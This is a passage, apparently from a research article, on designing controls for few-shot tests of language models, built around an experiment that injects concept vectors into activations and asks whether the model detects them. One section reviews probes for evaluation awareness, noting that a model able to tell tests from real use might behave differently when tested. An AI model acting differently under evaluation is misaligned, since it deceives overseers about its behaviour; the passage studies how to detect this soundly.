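In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested six models that accept both audio and text. The models had to transcribe speech, recognise a speaker's emotion or gender, and answer questions about recordings, in a required format such as capital letters. Although the instructions stated both the task and the format, adding a single demonstration raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 60.12% to 98.58% in Phi-4-Multimodal and from 66.80% to 97.98% in BLSP-Emo. Task performance stayed roughly flat, even with eight demonstrations. If the scoring had required the right format, these models would have seemed to get much better at understanding speech.

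Piao and colleagues then removed all the instructions and shuffled the answers among the recordings in the demonstrations. The two models they examined followed the answer format as well as before. Emotion recognition hardly changed, and gender recognition got worse in only one model, but transcription got much worse in both. These models could transcribe well when the prompt asked for it, so the correct pairs had not taught them how. More likely, the pairs had shown them that transcription was the task, which is hard to guess from a recording and an unrelated sentence. A score that depends on correct pairing is therefore not always a sign of task learning, because a model sometimes needs the pairing just to recognise the task.

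How much a model uses the pairing also depends on its training. MetaICL, one of the models that Min and colleagues tested, had extra training on many tasks presented as demonstrations, and random labels lowered its score by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. *Watch and Learn* (2026) reports the opposite for models trained on visual examples whose rule the text did not state. Shuffling the answers or the images lowered these models' scores by 33 to 52 points, and the score of the model without this training fell much less. MetaICL could often do without the pairing, whereas the visual tasks gave a model little other information to use.

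### Longer prompts

Adding demonstrations also makes a prompt longer. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026), few-shot prompts were five to eight times as long as zero-shot ones. As a control, Ovcharov replaced the demonstrations with random text of the same length, then compared how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their zero-shot values. The random text accounted for 11% to 79% of the movement, depending on the model.

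Across ten models, the total movement of activations did not predict how much demonstrations improved accuracy on a news task. Movement beyond that caused by random text did predict it, with a correlation of 0.65 (0.50 without one unusual model). Ten models are too few to be confident about the size of the relationship, and random text differs from demonstrations in more than meaning. Ovcharov used the random-text control to interpret activations, but a researcher could also score the model's answers to the same prompts. This seems worth doing for the injection test, because six earlier trials change the activations to which the experimenter adds the steering vector. That change could make the same vector easier or harder to detect even if the answers in those trials taught the model nothing.

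### How much can improve without the rule

On familiar tasks, a few-shot gain can depend hardly at all on the rule that links inputs to answers. The most extreme figure comes from MetaICL, which kept 95% of its gain in classification when Min and colleagues gave it examples that could not have taught it the task: random sentences from an unrelated collection, paired with labels chosen at random from the correct set.

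A model may score about as well with random labels as with correct ones. Whether this shows that it already had the ability depends on what the score measures. Suppose a base model gives a usable answer in only 20% of injection trials and guesses when it does, so its accuracy is 10%. Six demonstrations with random labels make every answer usable. If the model still guesses, its accuracy rises to 50%, and correct labels might do no better, although the model can't detect anything. In another model, discrimination might be well above zero and almost the same with random labels as with correct ones. This model can tell the trials apart, and on average the random labels gave it no rule for doing so. That is good evidence of a latent mechanism, unless the injection itself pushes the model towards "yes".

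Random labels are correct half the time on average, but with only six demonstrations, they can be mostly correct or mostly wrong in a single prompt. If a researcher randomly assigns three yes and three no labels to three injection trials and three control trials, all six labels will be correct in one prompt out of 20 and all six will be reversed in another. Four of the six will be correct in nine prompts out of 20. A model that learns from mostly correct labels and ignores mostly wrong ones could get a modest positive score. The researcher should therefore use many different random assignments and report discrimination separately for each number of correct labels.

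A collapse in performance under random labels is harder to interpret. The model may have needed correct labels to learn the rule, or the contradictory labels may have overridden a mechanism it already had, as uniform labels did in Liu's experiments. Success with random labels can therefore be much stronger evidence for a latent mechanism than failure is against one.

Randomizing the labels also leaves the demonstrated trials in the prompt, so a base model could still compare the seventh trial with the earlier ones. A format-only control rules out that comparison.

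## Can a prompt fix the format without showing the behaviour?

An ideal format-only control would get a model to answer in a usable form without helping it decide which answer is right. Researchers can get close to this in several ways, but each either gives the model extra information or makes the test harder.

Psychologists who study children use the term "task demand" for a feature of a test that causes difficulty for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Hu and Frank apply the term to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. For example, using larger numbers in an arithmetic test makes the arithmetic itself harder, whereas turning the sums into word problems changes the task demands even if the numbers stay the same. A format-only control should remove the demand of answering in the right form, but it can also add a new one.

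In the injection test, the bare question for a base model might be: "An experimenter sometimes injects a concept into a language model's activations. Did the experimenter inject one on this trial? Answer:". Each control below changes this prompt, the scoring or the model.

### Scoring the allowed answers

The researcher can leave the prompt alone and look up the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word:

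s = log P(yes | prompt) − log P(no | prompt)

A positive s counts as a yes and a negative s as a no, so every trial gets a usable answer. The value of s can also show a difference between trials when the model would never write "yes". Suppose P(no) is always 0.20, while P(yes) is 0.02 with an injection and 0.005 without one. Then s is about −2.3 in injection trials and −3.7 in control trials. A cut-off of −3 would separate the two groups, even though every trial counts as a no.

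But a researcher who chooses the cut-off from trials with known answers has supplied part of the rule for reporting an injection. It is safer to decide in advance that a higher s means yes, then count how often an injection trial has a higher s than a control trial. With no signal, this would happen 50% of the time. The researcher still needs Lindsey's check with unrelated questions, because the injected vector may make "yes" more likely after any question.

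Probabilities can reveal answers that a model only just fails to write. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied pruning, which removes some of a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. They removed about half the weights of Qwen3-8B and tested it on questions about short passages in nine languages. For many questions, the pruned model no longer wrote the right answer but still gave it a higher probability than three wrong ones. In these cases, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 among about 152,000 possible tokens.

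However, the model still has to understand the question. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared direct measurements of probability with questions about language. In one task, the direct method gave the model "The archer released the" and compared the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview". The prompted method quoted the same words and asked which word was more likely to come next. Both methods used probabilities, so the model never had to write anything. Across six models and four tasks, the direct method nearly always did best, and the two methods agreed less as the task became less like predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. They used no demonstrations, and left open whether adding them would make the two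 methods agree more.

The injection test has no obvious direct version. A model's knowledge of archery affects the probabilities of ordinary sentences, but it's hard to think of one that would become more likely only if the model had detected an injection. An injected "bread" vector could make sentences about bread more likely without any detection. So with probability scoring, the model no longer has to write a one-word answer, but it still has to interpret an odd question about activations.

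It also matters which answers the researcher scores. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, scoring either the option letters or the text of the options. On easy science questions, letters gave an average accuracy of 89.1% and text gave 62.6%. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a passage continues, letters gave 34.4% and text 70.8%. Demonstrations narrowed these gaps, but even ten often didn't close them. A detection test could likewise give different results depending on whether the researcher scores "yes" and "no", "A" and "B", or whole sentences, so a failure isn't very informative if only one of these was tried.

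### A written instruction

A researcher can add an instruction such as "Reply with one word, either yes or no." Developers often put a line like this in a chat model's system prompt, which sets rules before the user's first message. A base model may continue the instruction as if it were ordinary text, so the instruction probably works better at the top of a prompt that looks like a questionnaire.

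Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared an instruction with demonstrations in a small experiment. They asked Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini to classify online comments as toxic (true) or not (false). With neither an instruction nor demonstrations, almost none of the model's answers were usable. Two or four demonstrations made many more of them usable, but also shifted the answers towards the demonstrations' 50:50 split of true and false, although 89.2% of the comments in the dataset were false. With a system prompt telling the model to respond only with "True" or "False", nearly all its answers were usable without demonstrations, and adding demonstrations hardly changed the answers.

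This result comes from one model on one dataset, but in a detection test the same shift would raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate of a model with no signal. On the toxic comments, the shift could instead lower accuracy, because a model that can't tell the comments apart would score 89.2% by always answering false and 50% by guessing evenly.

An instruction doesn't always produce usable answers. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, the prompt listed four news categories, with an instruction to give only the category name. Without demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B still had an F1 of 0.525 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and wrong ones). One demonstration raised it to 0.865. A single example shows only one of the four categories, so it can hardly have taught the model to sort news. But with eight demonstrations, F1 fell back to 0.553. The larger Llama 3.3 70B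 fell from 0.907 with no demonstrations to 0.635 with two, even after a correction to the program that reads the answers. This may be partly because two demonstrations cover at most two of the four categories.

Instructions that name the allowed answers also reveal some information. In a yes-or-no test, they reveal only what the question already implies, and guessing can't distinguish trials with an injected concept from trials without one. The problem is greater when the model must also name the concept. If the prompt lists "bread, justice, volcano or river", a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Worse, an injected "bread" vector may make the word "bread" more likely, so the model could pick it from the list without having detected anything.

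Wen and colleagues measured how a list of candidate answers affects accuracy. Accuracy was 46.9% when the model answered without a list, and 75.8% when the prompt listed the right answer with three wrong ones. It was 42.2% with only the three wrong answers, and 32.1% with four unrelated candidates. Lists without the right answer lowered accuracy, so the list evidently did not help by showing what an answer looks like. A format-only control that lists only wrong or unrelated candidates could therefore make a capable model look worse than the question alone would.

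An instruction can even rule out the correct answer. Desai and colleagues found this on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions. Their instruction asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route, such as "west north". Of the 53 models in their study, 47 got all 52 wrong.

### Demonstrations from an unrelated task

The format-only control in the two-by-two table used unrelated yes-or-no questions. A short version of the prompt would be: "Is copper a metal? Answer: yes. Is Lisbon in Norway? Answer: no." The injection question would follow in the same layout. A full version would have three questions answered yes and three answered no, in varying order, with no injection during any of the six.

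The prompt contains no earlier trials, so the model can't learn from it what an injection looks like. The prompt does show that "yes" goes with true statements, which is part of any rule for reporting an injection, though most base models have presumably learned this already. It also resembles a general-knowledge quiz, where "no" may be the most plausible answer to a strange question about activations, whatever has happened inside the model.

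Questions about the prompt itself, such as "Does this line contain the word 'river'?", would be a closer match. They show that the answer depends on the current input and not on facts about the world. This makes a false failure less likely, but it also gives the model more help with the behaviour. Running both versions is a reasonable compromise. If discrimination appears only with the closer version, the researcher should report that.

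Even demonstrations of the task can work mainly through format. Wen and colleagues added one demonstration in the same language, with its own passage, question and answer, and compared the original Qwen model with the pruned one. The gap in accuracy fell from 12.5 percentage points to 1.0 in Arabic, from 23.5 to 5.5 in Swahili and from 14.0 to 3.5 in Russian, but only from 10.0 to 7.5 in Bengali. One example is far too little to teach a model to read Arabic, so most of the apparent damage there was not a loss of that ability. Wen and colleagues think pruning had made the right answers slightly less likely than competing answers, and acknowledge that the example may also have clarified the expected form or style.

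One of their own cases suggests that style played some part. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". The scoring counted the second answer as wrong, although 1427 is in the 15th century.

### Where the demonstrations go

The position of the demonstrations can matter as much as their content. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tested small post-trained models on 2,365 four-option science questions. They scored the probabilities of the option letters, so no model could fail by giving an unusable answer. They placed two solved questions either directly above the test question in the same message, or in earlier turns of the conversation, with the user asking each question and the assistant answering it.

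With one wording of the instructions, Llama-3.2-3B answered 88.2% of the questions correctly without demonstrations, 36.6% with the two examples in the message, and 89.5% with the same examples as earlier turns. With a different wording, Llama-3.2-1B answered 48.9% correctly without demonstrations, 26.8% (barely above chance) with the examples in the message, and 74.1% with them as earlier turns. Falcon3-3B's accuracy hardly changed.

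The drop was large enough to reverse rankings. On average across 16 combinations of wording and option order, Qwen2-1.5B scored 3.8 points below Llama-3.2-3B without demonstrations and 16.6 points above it with two demonstrations in the message. Someone who saw only the second comparison would conclude that Qwen knows more science.

Base models have no training on chat turns, so the exact effect may not carry over to them. But if the format-only control and the few-shot test use different layouts, a researcher can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the behaviour or the layout. The control and the test should use the same layout, the same number of demonstrations and roughly the same length of text.

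### The same trial with both answers

Another control shows the task but makes the answers useless as a guide to the rule. In a film-review task, the prompt would contain the same review twice, once with "positive" and once with "negative". For the injection test, it would contain four copies of "Did the experimenter inject a concept on this trial? Answer:". The experimenter injects the same vector in two of them and nothing in the other two, and each pair has one "yes" and one "no". In every prompt:

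P(yes | injection) = P(yes | no injection) = 1/2

No prompt here favours the right rule over its opposite, whereas random labels achieve this only on average. The four demonstrations can come in 24 orders, and "yes" is the last answer in half of them, so using all 24 also balances the effect of the model's tendency to repeat the latest answer.

The prompt still includes trials with and without an injection, so the model can compare the test trial with them. The test trial could resemble one pair more than the other, but the prompt doesn't show which answer goes with that pair. Good discrimination under this control is therefore strong evidence that the labels did not supply the rule.

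As with random labels, a failure is much weaker evidence, because the contradictory answers may make a model ignore a signal it would otherwise have reported.

### Starting the model's answer

The researcher can also write the first words of the answer and let the model continue. For a base model, the prompt could end with "In one word, yes or no, the answer is". With many chat models, the researcher can write the start of the assistant's reply in the same way.

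This deals with models that begin with an explanation, a common cause of unusable answers. Desai and colleagues found that some benchmarks allowed only 25 tokens for an answer. That was enough when demonstrations led models to answer at once, but not when a model without demonstrations began with a preamble. On one of the benchmarks they excluded for such problems, Llama 2 70B gave no usable answers.

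The opening has to be neutral. "Yes, I notice" supplies the answer, and even "I notice" suggests it. An opening like "The injected concept is" assumes there was an injection, so it can test whether the model names the right concept but not whether it detects an injection. Some introspection tests force an answer this way. Even a neutral opening makes the model answer before it can work anything out, which could hide an ability that needs intermediate steps.

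### Training on the format

A researcher can fine-tune the model instead of changing the prompt. Training on a few hundred unrelated yes-or-no questions, laid out like the detection test, should be enough to make most base models answer in one word. The test prompt then needs only the question, without demonstrations.

The training data contain no injections, so they can't directly teach the rule. But training changes the model slightly, from weights θ to θ′, so the test measures f(q; θ′) when the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about θ. Besides fixing the format, training on correct answers could make the model more inclined to answer truthfully in general, or connect an internal signal to the word "yes".

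Comparing the two versions of Gemma 3 27B raises this problem on a much larger scale. The post-trained version could tell injection trials from control trials and the base version could not, but post-training teaches a model much else besides how to answer. Training briefly on a narrow set of questions limits the side effects. The researcher can also train a second copy on the same questions with shuffled answers, which teaches the form without rewarding correct answers. If that copy can also tell the two kinds of trial apart, the training probably only made an existing signal usable. If it can't, it may just have learned to ignore the question.

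### When a classifier reads the format

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, shows what can happen when format and the property of interest always vary together. This ability matters because a model that has it might behave differently when tested. Several studies have looked for it by training probes to separate activations for benchmark questions from those for ordinary user messages. But benchmark questions also have a distinctive form, often with lettered options, so a probe could separate the two by format alone.

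Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed the two properties, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A standard probe learned from benchmark questions and user messages only, which Devbunova had matched for length. A second probe learned from all four kinds of prompt. The percentages are the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation:

| Kind of prompt | Format | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
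|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of dialogues from a test set | Casual | 0% | 100% |
| User messages | Casual | 0% | 0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe followed the format almost perfectly. Rewriting user messages in an academic tone, without a benchmark layout, had practically no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout, not to formal language. This is a serious problem for studies that treat such a probe's accuracy as evidence of evaluation awareness. The result doesn't show that models lack this awareness, and Devbunova doesn't claim that it does.

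The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Devbunova takes it as a sign that a probe can learn the context once format no longer reveals it. However, the benchmark questions came from three datasets, the dialogue lines from a fourth and all the user messages from a fifth, so the probe may have learned to recognise the sources. The dialogue lines were also shorter than the other prompts, and the opening line of a dialogue may contain nothing that marks it as part of a test. As for the rewritten messages, a user's question arguably becomes a test question once it has four lettered options.

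The same crossing is easy to apply to the injection test. Half of the injection trials and half of the control trials could use one layout and the rest another, and the test could use wordings that did not appear in the demonstrations. A model that answers by layout would then have equal hit and false-alarm rates.

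## Which test questions make the explanations disagree?

The controls in the last section keep the target behaviour out of the prompt. When the demonstrations have to show that behaviour, a researcher can still look for test questions on which a latent mechanism, in-context rule learning and surface copying would produce different answers. For example, the sums in this prompt are again one too high: "1 + 3 = 5; 2 + 3 = 6; 3 + 3 = 7; 10 + 4 =". A model that continues the sequence 5, 6, 7 writes 8. A model that has learned from the prompt to add an extra one writes 15, and a model that adds as it learned to in training writes 14.

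Few tests separate all three so neatly. For five kinds of test, the explanations predict the following:

| Test | Latent mechanism | In-context rule learning | Surface copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question that breaks a pattern in the demonstrated answers | Right answer | Right answer | Answer that continues the pattern |
| Case outside the demonstrated range or category | Right answer, within the mechanism's limits | Right answer only if the inferred rule extends that far | Answer that continues the pattern |
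| Demonstrations of the reversed rule | Usual answer, or a reluctant switch | Reversed answer | Answer that continues the pattern |
| Scrambled demonstrations | Little loss if the task and format are still clear | Large loss | Little change if the answers keep their order |
| Matched arbitrary rule | Much lower accuracy than on the target rule | About the same accuracy as on the target rule | Chance on both, if the answers are balanced |

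These predictions apply when only one explanation is true. A real model may have a weak mechanism and also learn from the demonstrations, and on some prompts a strong pattern may override both.

### Breaking a pattern in the answers

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. In the repeated-answer tests, every demonstration has the same answer and the test question has a different one. In one algebra prompt, the unknown is 83 in every demonstration and 16 in the test question. Other versions have the model trace a line of code, count letters or judge simple arguments.

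In the successive-answer tests, the demonstrated answers form a series. One prompt contains 32 easy sums with the answers 1 to 32, followed by "68 - 62". A model that continues the series will answer 33 instead of the correct 6. Other series use even numbers, number words or letters of the alphabet.

Wen and colleagues compared the model's probability for the right answer with its probability for the answer that fits the pattern. A model with no preference between the two would score about 50%. They resampled the demonstrations with four random seeds and averaged the results.

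On the sums, OLMo3-32B, a base model with 32 billion weights, scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The drop and recovery took about 40 billion tokens, less than 2% of the training up to that point. Similar swings appeared on other tests and in Apertus, another family of models. The smaller OLMo3-7B stayed near 0% on letter counting throughout.

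Wen and colleagues checked several mundane explanations for the swings. Scores on ten ordinary datasets, including maths word problems, stayed stable over the same training, so the models were not erratic in general. The swings remained when they measured the difference between the two probabilities instead of counting right answers. One more training step hardly changed the probabilities, and averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

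Their own explanation is that mechanisms for copying and for solving the task compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which one dominates. In a small experiment that supports this, they continued training one checkpoint on data chosen to favour either copying or solving the sums, and its behaviour stayed with whichever one the data favoured.

OLMo3-32B could almost certainly still subtract at 2.19 trillion tokens. Its score of 0% is therefore a false failure caused by the demonstrations, like those Liu produced by giving every example the same label. A researcher who sees a score far below chance can reorder the demonstrations so that their answers don't form a series, then test again.

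Passing such a test rules out copying of that pattern, but not in-context rule learning. This hardly matters for subtraction, because nobody doubts that models learn it in training, but it matters a great deal in the injection test, where a model that has inferred a rule about large activations from the prompt passes as easily as one with a latent mechanism. When there are only two possible answers, the test questions should also break the pattern in both directions, since a model that nearly always answers "no" would pass whenever "no" is correct.

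### What one checkpoint can support

A researcher who tested OLMo3-32B only at 2.19 trillion training tokens would conclude that it copies, while one who tested it 20 billion tokens later would conclude that it doesn't. Each conclusion is true of the checkpoint tested, but one checkpoint is weak evidence for the broader claims researchers usually want to make, such as that base models of this size lack an ability.

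Training for longer does not reliably solve the problem. Wen and colleagues picked two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, from 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens, because the earlier one did better on their tests. Its advantage apparently survived post-training. After the same extra training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%.

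One dataset isn't enough either. On the reversed-label tests described below, results on two collections of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints, and results on sentiment and topic tasks had a correlation near zero. Where developers publish intermediate checkpoints, testing several neighbouring ones on several datasets seems well worth doing. Where they don't, a researcher can at least test more than one model.

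### Cases the demonstrations did not cover

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, used made-up words to separate copying from combining rules. One of their prompts gives four endings: -il for small, -or for big, -um for one and -nak for many. It then shows three of the four possible combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and ends with "big many wug =". Combining the endings gives wug-or-nak. Reusing the ending of the closest example gives wug-or-um. The measure is the copied form's share of the probability that the model gives to these two answers:

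P(copy) = p(copied) / (p(copied) + p(correct))

P(copy) was at least 0.70 for six of the 17 models, at most 0.30 for eight, and in between for three. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B mostly copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B favoured the correct form. Replacing the made-up words with short codes or Southern Quechua word forms left the models in much the same order.

This copying is less crude than surface copying because a model has to use both the new word and "big" to produce wug-or-um. The endings also change from prompt to prompt, so no model can have learned them in training. A correct answer is therefore evidence that the model learned the rule in context, and the test helps measure how well a particular model does this. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers only one kind of rule.

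They also tested checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. They blocked the model's access to single words in the prompt and found that, somewhere between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the word "many" began to influence the answer more than the copied ending did. The model didn't beat chance at choosing among four answers until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it didn't write the missing form unaided until about 3.6 trillion. A model can thus have partly learned a rule while it still fails the test. And a model may pass a test that compares the probabilities of given answers, as Wen and colleagues' does, even if it wouldn't write those answers itself.

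New cases can separate in-context rule learning from a latent mechanism if a mechanism from training would cover them but a rule inferred from the demonstrations probably would not. Lampinen used more deeply nested sentences for this. In the injection test, the demonstrations could use strong injections of concrete nouns at one layer, and the test trial could use a weaker injection of an abstract noun at another layer. A rule about large activations at the demonstrated layer would fail on that trial.

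Wen and colleagues' truth test has a similar design. Its demonstrations are claims that are obviously true or obviously false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims are common misconceptions or surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that has inferred the rule "call it true if it sounds true" gets these wrong. Scores on this test also swung between checkpoints.

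Neither result is conclusive. The model may succeed because it inferred the broader rule "call it true if it is true", which fits the demonstrations equally well. It may fail only because the mechanism has limits, such as an inability to detect weak injections. The researcher can check this by adding the new kind of case to the demonstrations. If accuracy recovers, the cases were not inherently too hard, which makes a narrow rule a more likely cause of the earlier failure.

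### Reversing the rule

Wen and colleagues gave models 24 to 100 demonstrations with swapped labels, so that a positive film review was labeled "negative". As training went on, the models switched abruptly between following the swapped labels and keeping the usual ones. On long IMDB reviews, the small models kept the usual labels throughout.

Wen and colleagues consider it better for a model to follow the reversed labels, because doing so requires it to infer a new rule. But keeping the usual labels is better evidence of where an ability came from. A model that still answers "positive" after 64 reversed examples can't have learned what that answer means from the prompt. Following the reversed labels is harder to interpret, since the model may only have swapped the two words.

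It helps to measure accuracy after demonstrations of the usual rule and again after demonstrations of the reversed rule, scoring the answers each time by the rule demonstrated. Both rules divide the inputs in the same way, so a model with no prior leaning should score about equally on both. If accuracy is 90% with the usual rule and 88% with the reversed rule, the demonstrations could have taught either rule. If it is 90% and 35%, training had probably already linked the inputs to the usual answers. In the injection test, a push towards "yes" would produce the same gap, so Lindsey's check is still necessary.

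### Scrambling the demonstrations

Scrambling the words in the demonstrations keeps their length and vocabulary but destroys the pattern they show. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tried this on five small Pythia base models. The models saw four random words followed by the first two again, and had to predict the third. The task is a shortened form of a copying task from *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025). The prompt contained either the question alone, the question preceded by two complete examples, or the question preceded by the same two examples with their words in random order.

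Pythia-410M had an average accuracy of 75% with the bare question, 92% after proper examples and 49% after scrambled ones. The 43-point gap between proper and scrambled examples overstates how much proper examples help, because it combines a gain of about 17 points over the bare question with a loss of about 26 points from scrambling. Bayat Makou and colleagues state that their control cannot separate the benefit of coherent examples from the harm of scrambled ones. The split measured against the bare question is also rough, because adding examples lengthens the prompt and moves the question.

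Pythia-410M could clearly do this task without examples, but lost a third of its accuracy after a scrambled prefix. A collapse in accuracy after scrambling is therefore as hard to interpret as one under random labels. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, both kinds of prefix raised accuracy from 16% to about 27%, so the gain had little to do with the structure of the examples.

Shuffling labels, a milder form of scrambling, can also lower a larger model's score more than a smaller one's. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), a Qwen model with 235 billion weights scored 81.1% without demonstrations and 57.5% with 32 demonstrations whose labels were shuffled. The version with 2 billion weights stayed at about 63%.

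Scrambling sometimes hardly affects performance. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) put records of earlier attempts at a task into the prompt, then shuffled the middle steps so that they no longer made sense as a plan. For programming tasks, it mixed the lines of two working programs into one that would not run. Models did about as well with the broken records as with the originals. The paper attributes the benefit to the surface form of the records. In the table's terms, the result is compatible with a model that could already do the tasks and needed only a reminder of the format and the available actions.

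Scrambling can also reveal a simpler explanation for an apparent success. Earlier researchers had briefly trained language models further on sentences of one grammatical type and found that the models then predicted new sentences of that type better, which suggested that they represented its syntax. *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models* (2020) repeated the training with the words of each sentence in random order. The same-type advantage remained for six of the seven types, so similar vocabulary could explain at least some of it.

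### A matched arbitrary rule

A researcher can estimate how much a model could have learned from the demonstrations by showing it examples of a rule that its training cannot have taught it. The idea comes from research on probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that a probe that labels parts of speech may have learned to do so itself, even if the model does not represent grammar.

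For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random and trained probes on this control task. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A more flexible probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The flexible probe could memorise almost any labels, so its success on the real ones is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

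Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found the same problem with prompts. They tested how many facts BERT, a model that fills in missing words, could supply in sentences such as "Dante was born in ____". With handwritten prompts BERT got 31.1% right. With prompts that a program had optimised on up to 1,000 other facts of the same kind, it got 48.6%. Some of the extra correct answers may have come from patterns in those training facts rather than from what BERT already knew, because a simple classifier trained only on those facts, without BERT, got 24.6% of the test facts right. It could guess, for example, that an organisation with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA.

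Zhong and colleagues also optimised prompts for a copy of BERT with random weights, which had no stored facts, and still got some right answers. They then called a test fact easy if a classifier or a retrained copy of BERT could predict it from the training facts, and hard otherwise. The optimised prompts raised accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on the easy facts and from 24.3% to 33.0% on the hard ones. So the prompts probably added a good deal of information and also helped retrieve some facts BERT had already stored. They warn that some hard facts might still be predictable from the training facts in ways they had not found. Two years later, the survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) still described it as unclear whether better prompts add knowledge to the model.

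A model with random weights is no use as a control for demonstrations, because it can't follow them. The arbitrary rule fills this gap by keeping the trained model and changing what it has to learn. With the same number of demonstrations for both rules, the measure is:

head start = accuracy on the target rule − accuracy on the arbitrary rule

Suppose a model scores 85% on the target rule after six demonstrations. If it also scores 80% on an equally difficult arbitrary rule, it could have learned nearly all of what it needed from the prompt. If it scores only 52% on the arbitrary rule, close to guessing, six demonstrations are evidently not enough to teach it a rule of this kind, and training must have helped it with the target rule. The score on the arbitrary rule also gives an estimate of the chance that a model without the mechanism would succeed anyway, which the earlier Bayesian calculation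 had to assume.

For the injection test, the target rule might be "yes" after a "bread" vector is injected and "no" when there is no injection. The arbitrary rule could be "yes" after "bread" and "no" after "volcano", with the two answers swapped at random between prompts. Under the arbitrary rule, both kinds of trial contain an injection, so being able to detect injections doesn't help the model tell them apart.

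Matching the difficulty of the two kinds of trial takes some care. If the two vectors have the same length and are at right angles, the activations they produce are √2 times as far apart as the activations with and without an injection. The researcher would have to divide the injection strength by √2 in the two-vector trials to make the distances equal, and even then the model might find one difference easier to use.

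The word-label controls also have this difficulty. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best strategy for random word labels is to memorise them and guess the most common label for any new word. Grammar does not work this way, so an arbitrary rule for a few-shot test should apply to new inputs, as in a prompt from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) where invented words ending in -om go with "quil" and words ending in -ak go with "zorp".

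The control should also allow the same shortcuts as the real task. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could use position as a shortcut, because one label was more common early in a chain of reasoning. One of the paper's controls therefore gave all activations from the same position the same random label, so a probe could succeed only by identifying the position.

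Accuracy on an arbitrary rule depends on the model as well as on the learner. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) replaced the probe with a trained prefix to GPT-2's prompt. The prefix reached 74.48% accuracy on random word labels, but only 7.66% when GPT-2 had random weights. This dependence on the model makes it hard to measure the probe alone, but it suits a few-shot test, which aims to find out how much a particular model can learn from a given number of examples.

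A more serious worry is that the arbitrary rule may not be new to the model. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used triples of unrelated words in which the last word repeats either the first or the second. When it repeated the first, copying some activations from a ten-example prompt into a prompt with no examples raised the accuracy of Gemma 2-2B, a small base model, from 1% to 56%. Wessel concludes that the weights contain a mechanism for such rules before any demonstration. If the arbitrary rule has its own mechanism, the model will learn it unusually fast, and the head start measured against it will look too small. Using several unrelated arbitrary rules reduces this risk.

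### Counting demonstration sets

Suppose a researcher writes 20 sets of demonstrations and asks 50 questions after each. The 1,000 answers are not 1,000 independent trials, because all 50 questions in a group share the same examples, order and accidental patterns. If one set happens to end with three yes answers, that can bias the answers to all 50 of its questions.

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) changed only the order in which kinds of examples appeared, and the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models changed drastically. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) tried 24 orders for each of eight tasks and found that recent examples had more influence where the model had less prior knowledge. This is a problem when testing for an ability the model may not have. The same paper also sorted wrong answers by whether they matched the model's answer without demonstrations or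 the answer to another demonstration, which is an easy way to check whether copying caused an error.

If n is the total number of answers, m the number of questions per set, and ρ the correlation between answers that share a set, the effective number of independent trials is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 20 sets of 50 questions and ρ = 0.2, the effective number of trials is 1,000 / 10.8, or about 93. For an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points instead of the 1.4 that 1,000 independent trials would give. If ρ were 1, there would be only 20 effective trials. Asking 10 questions after each of 100 sets also takes 1,000 answers, but gives about 357 effective trials when ρ = 0.2.

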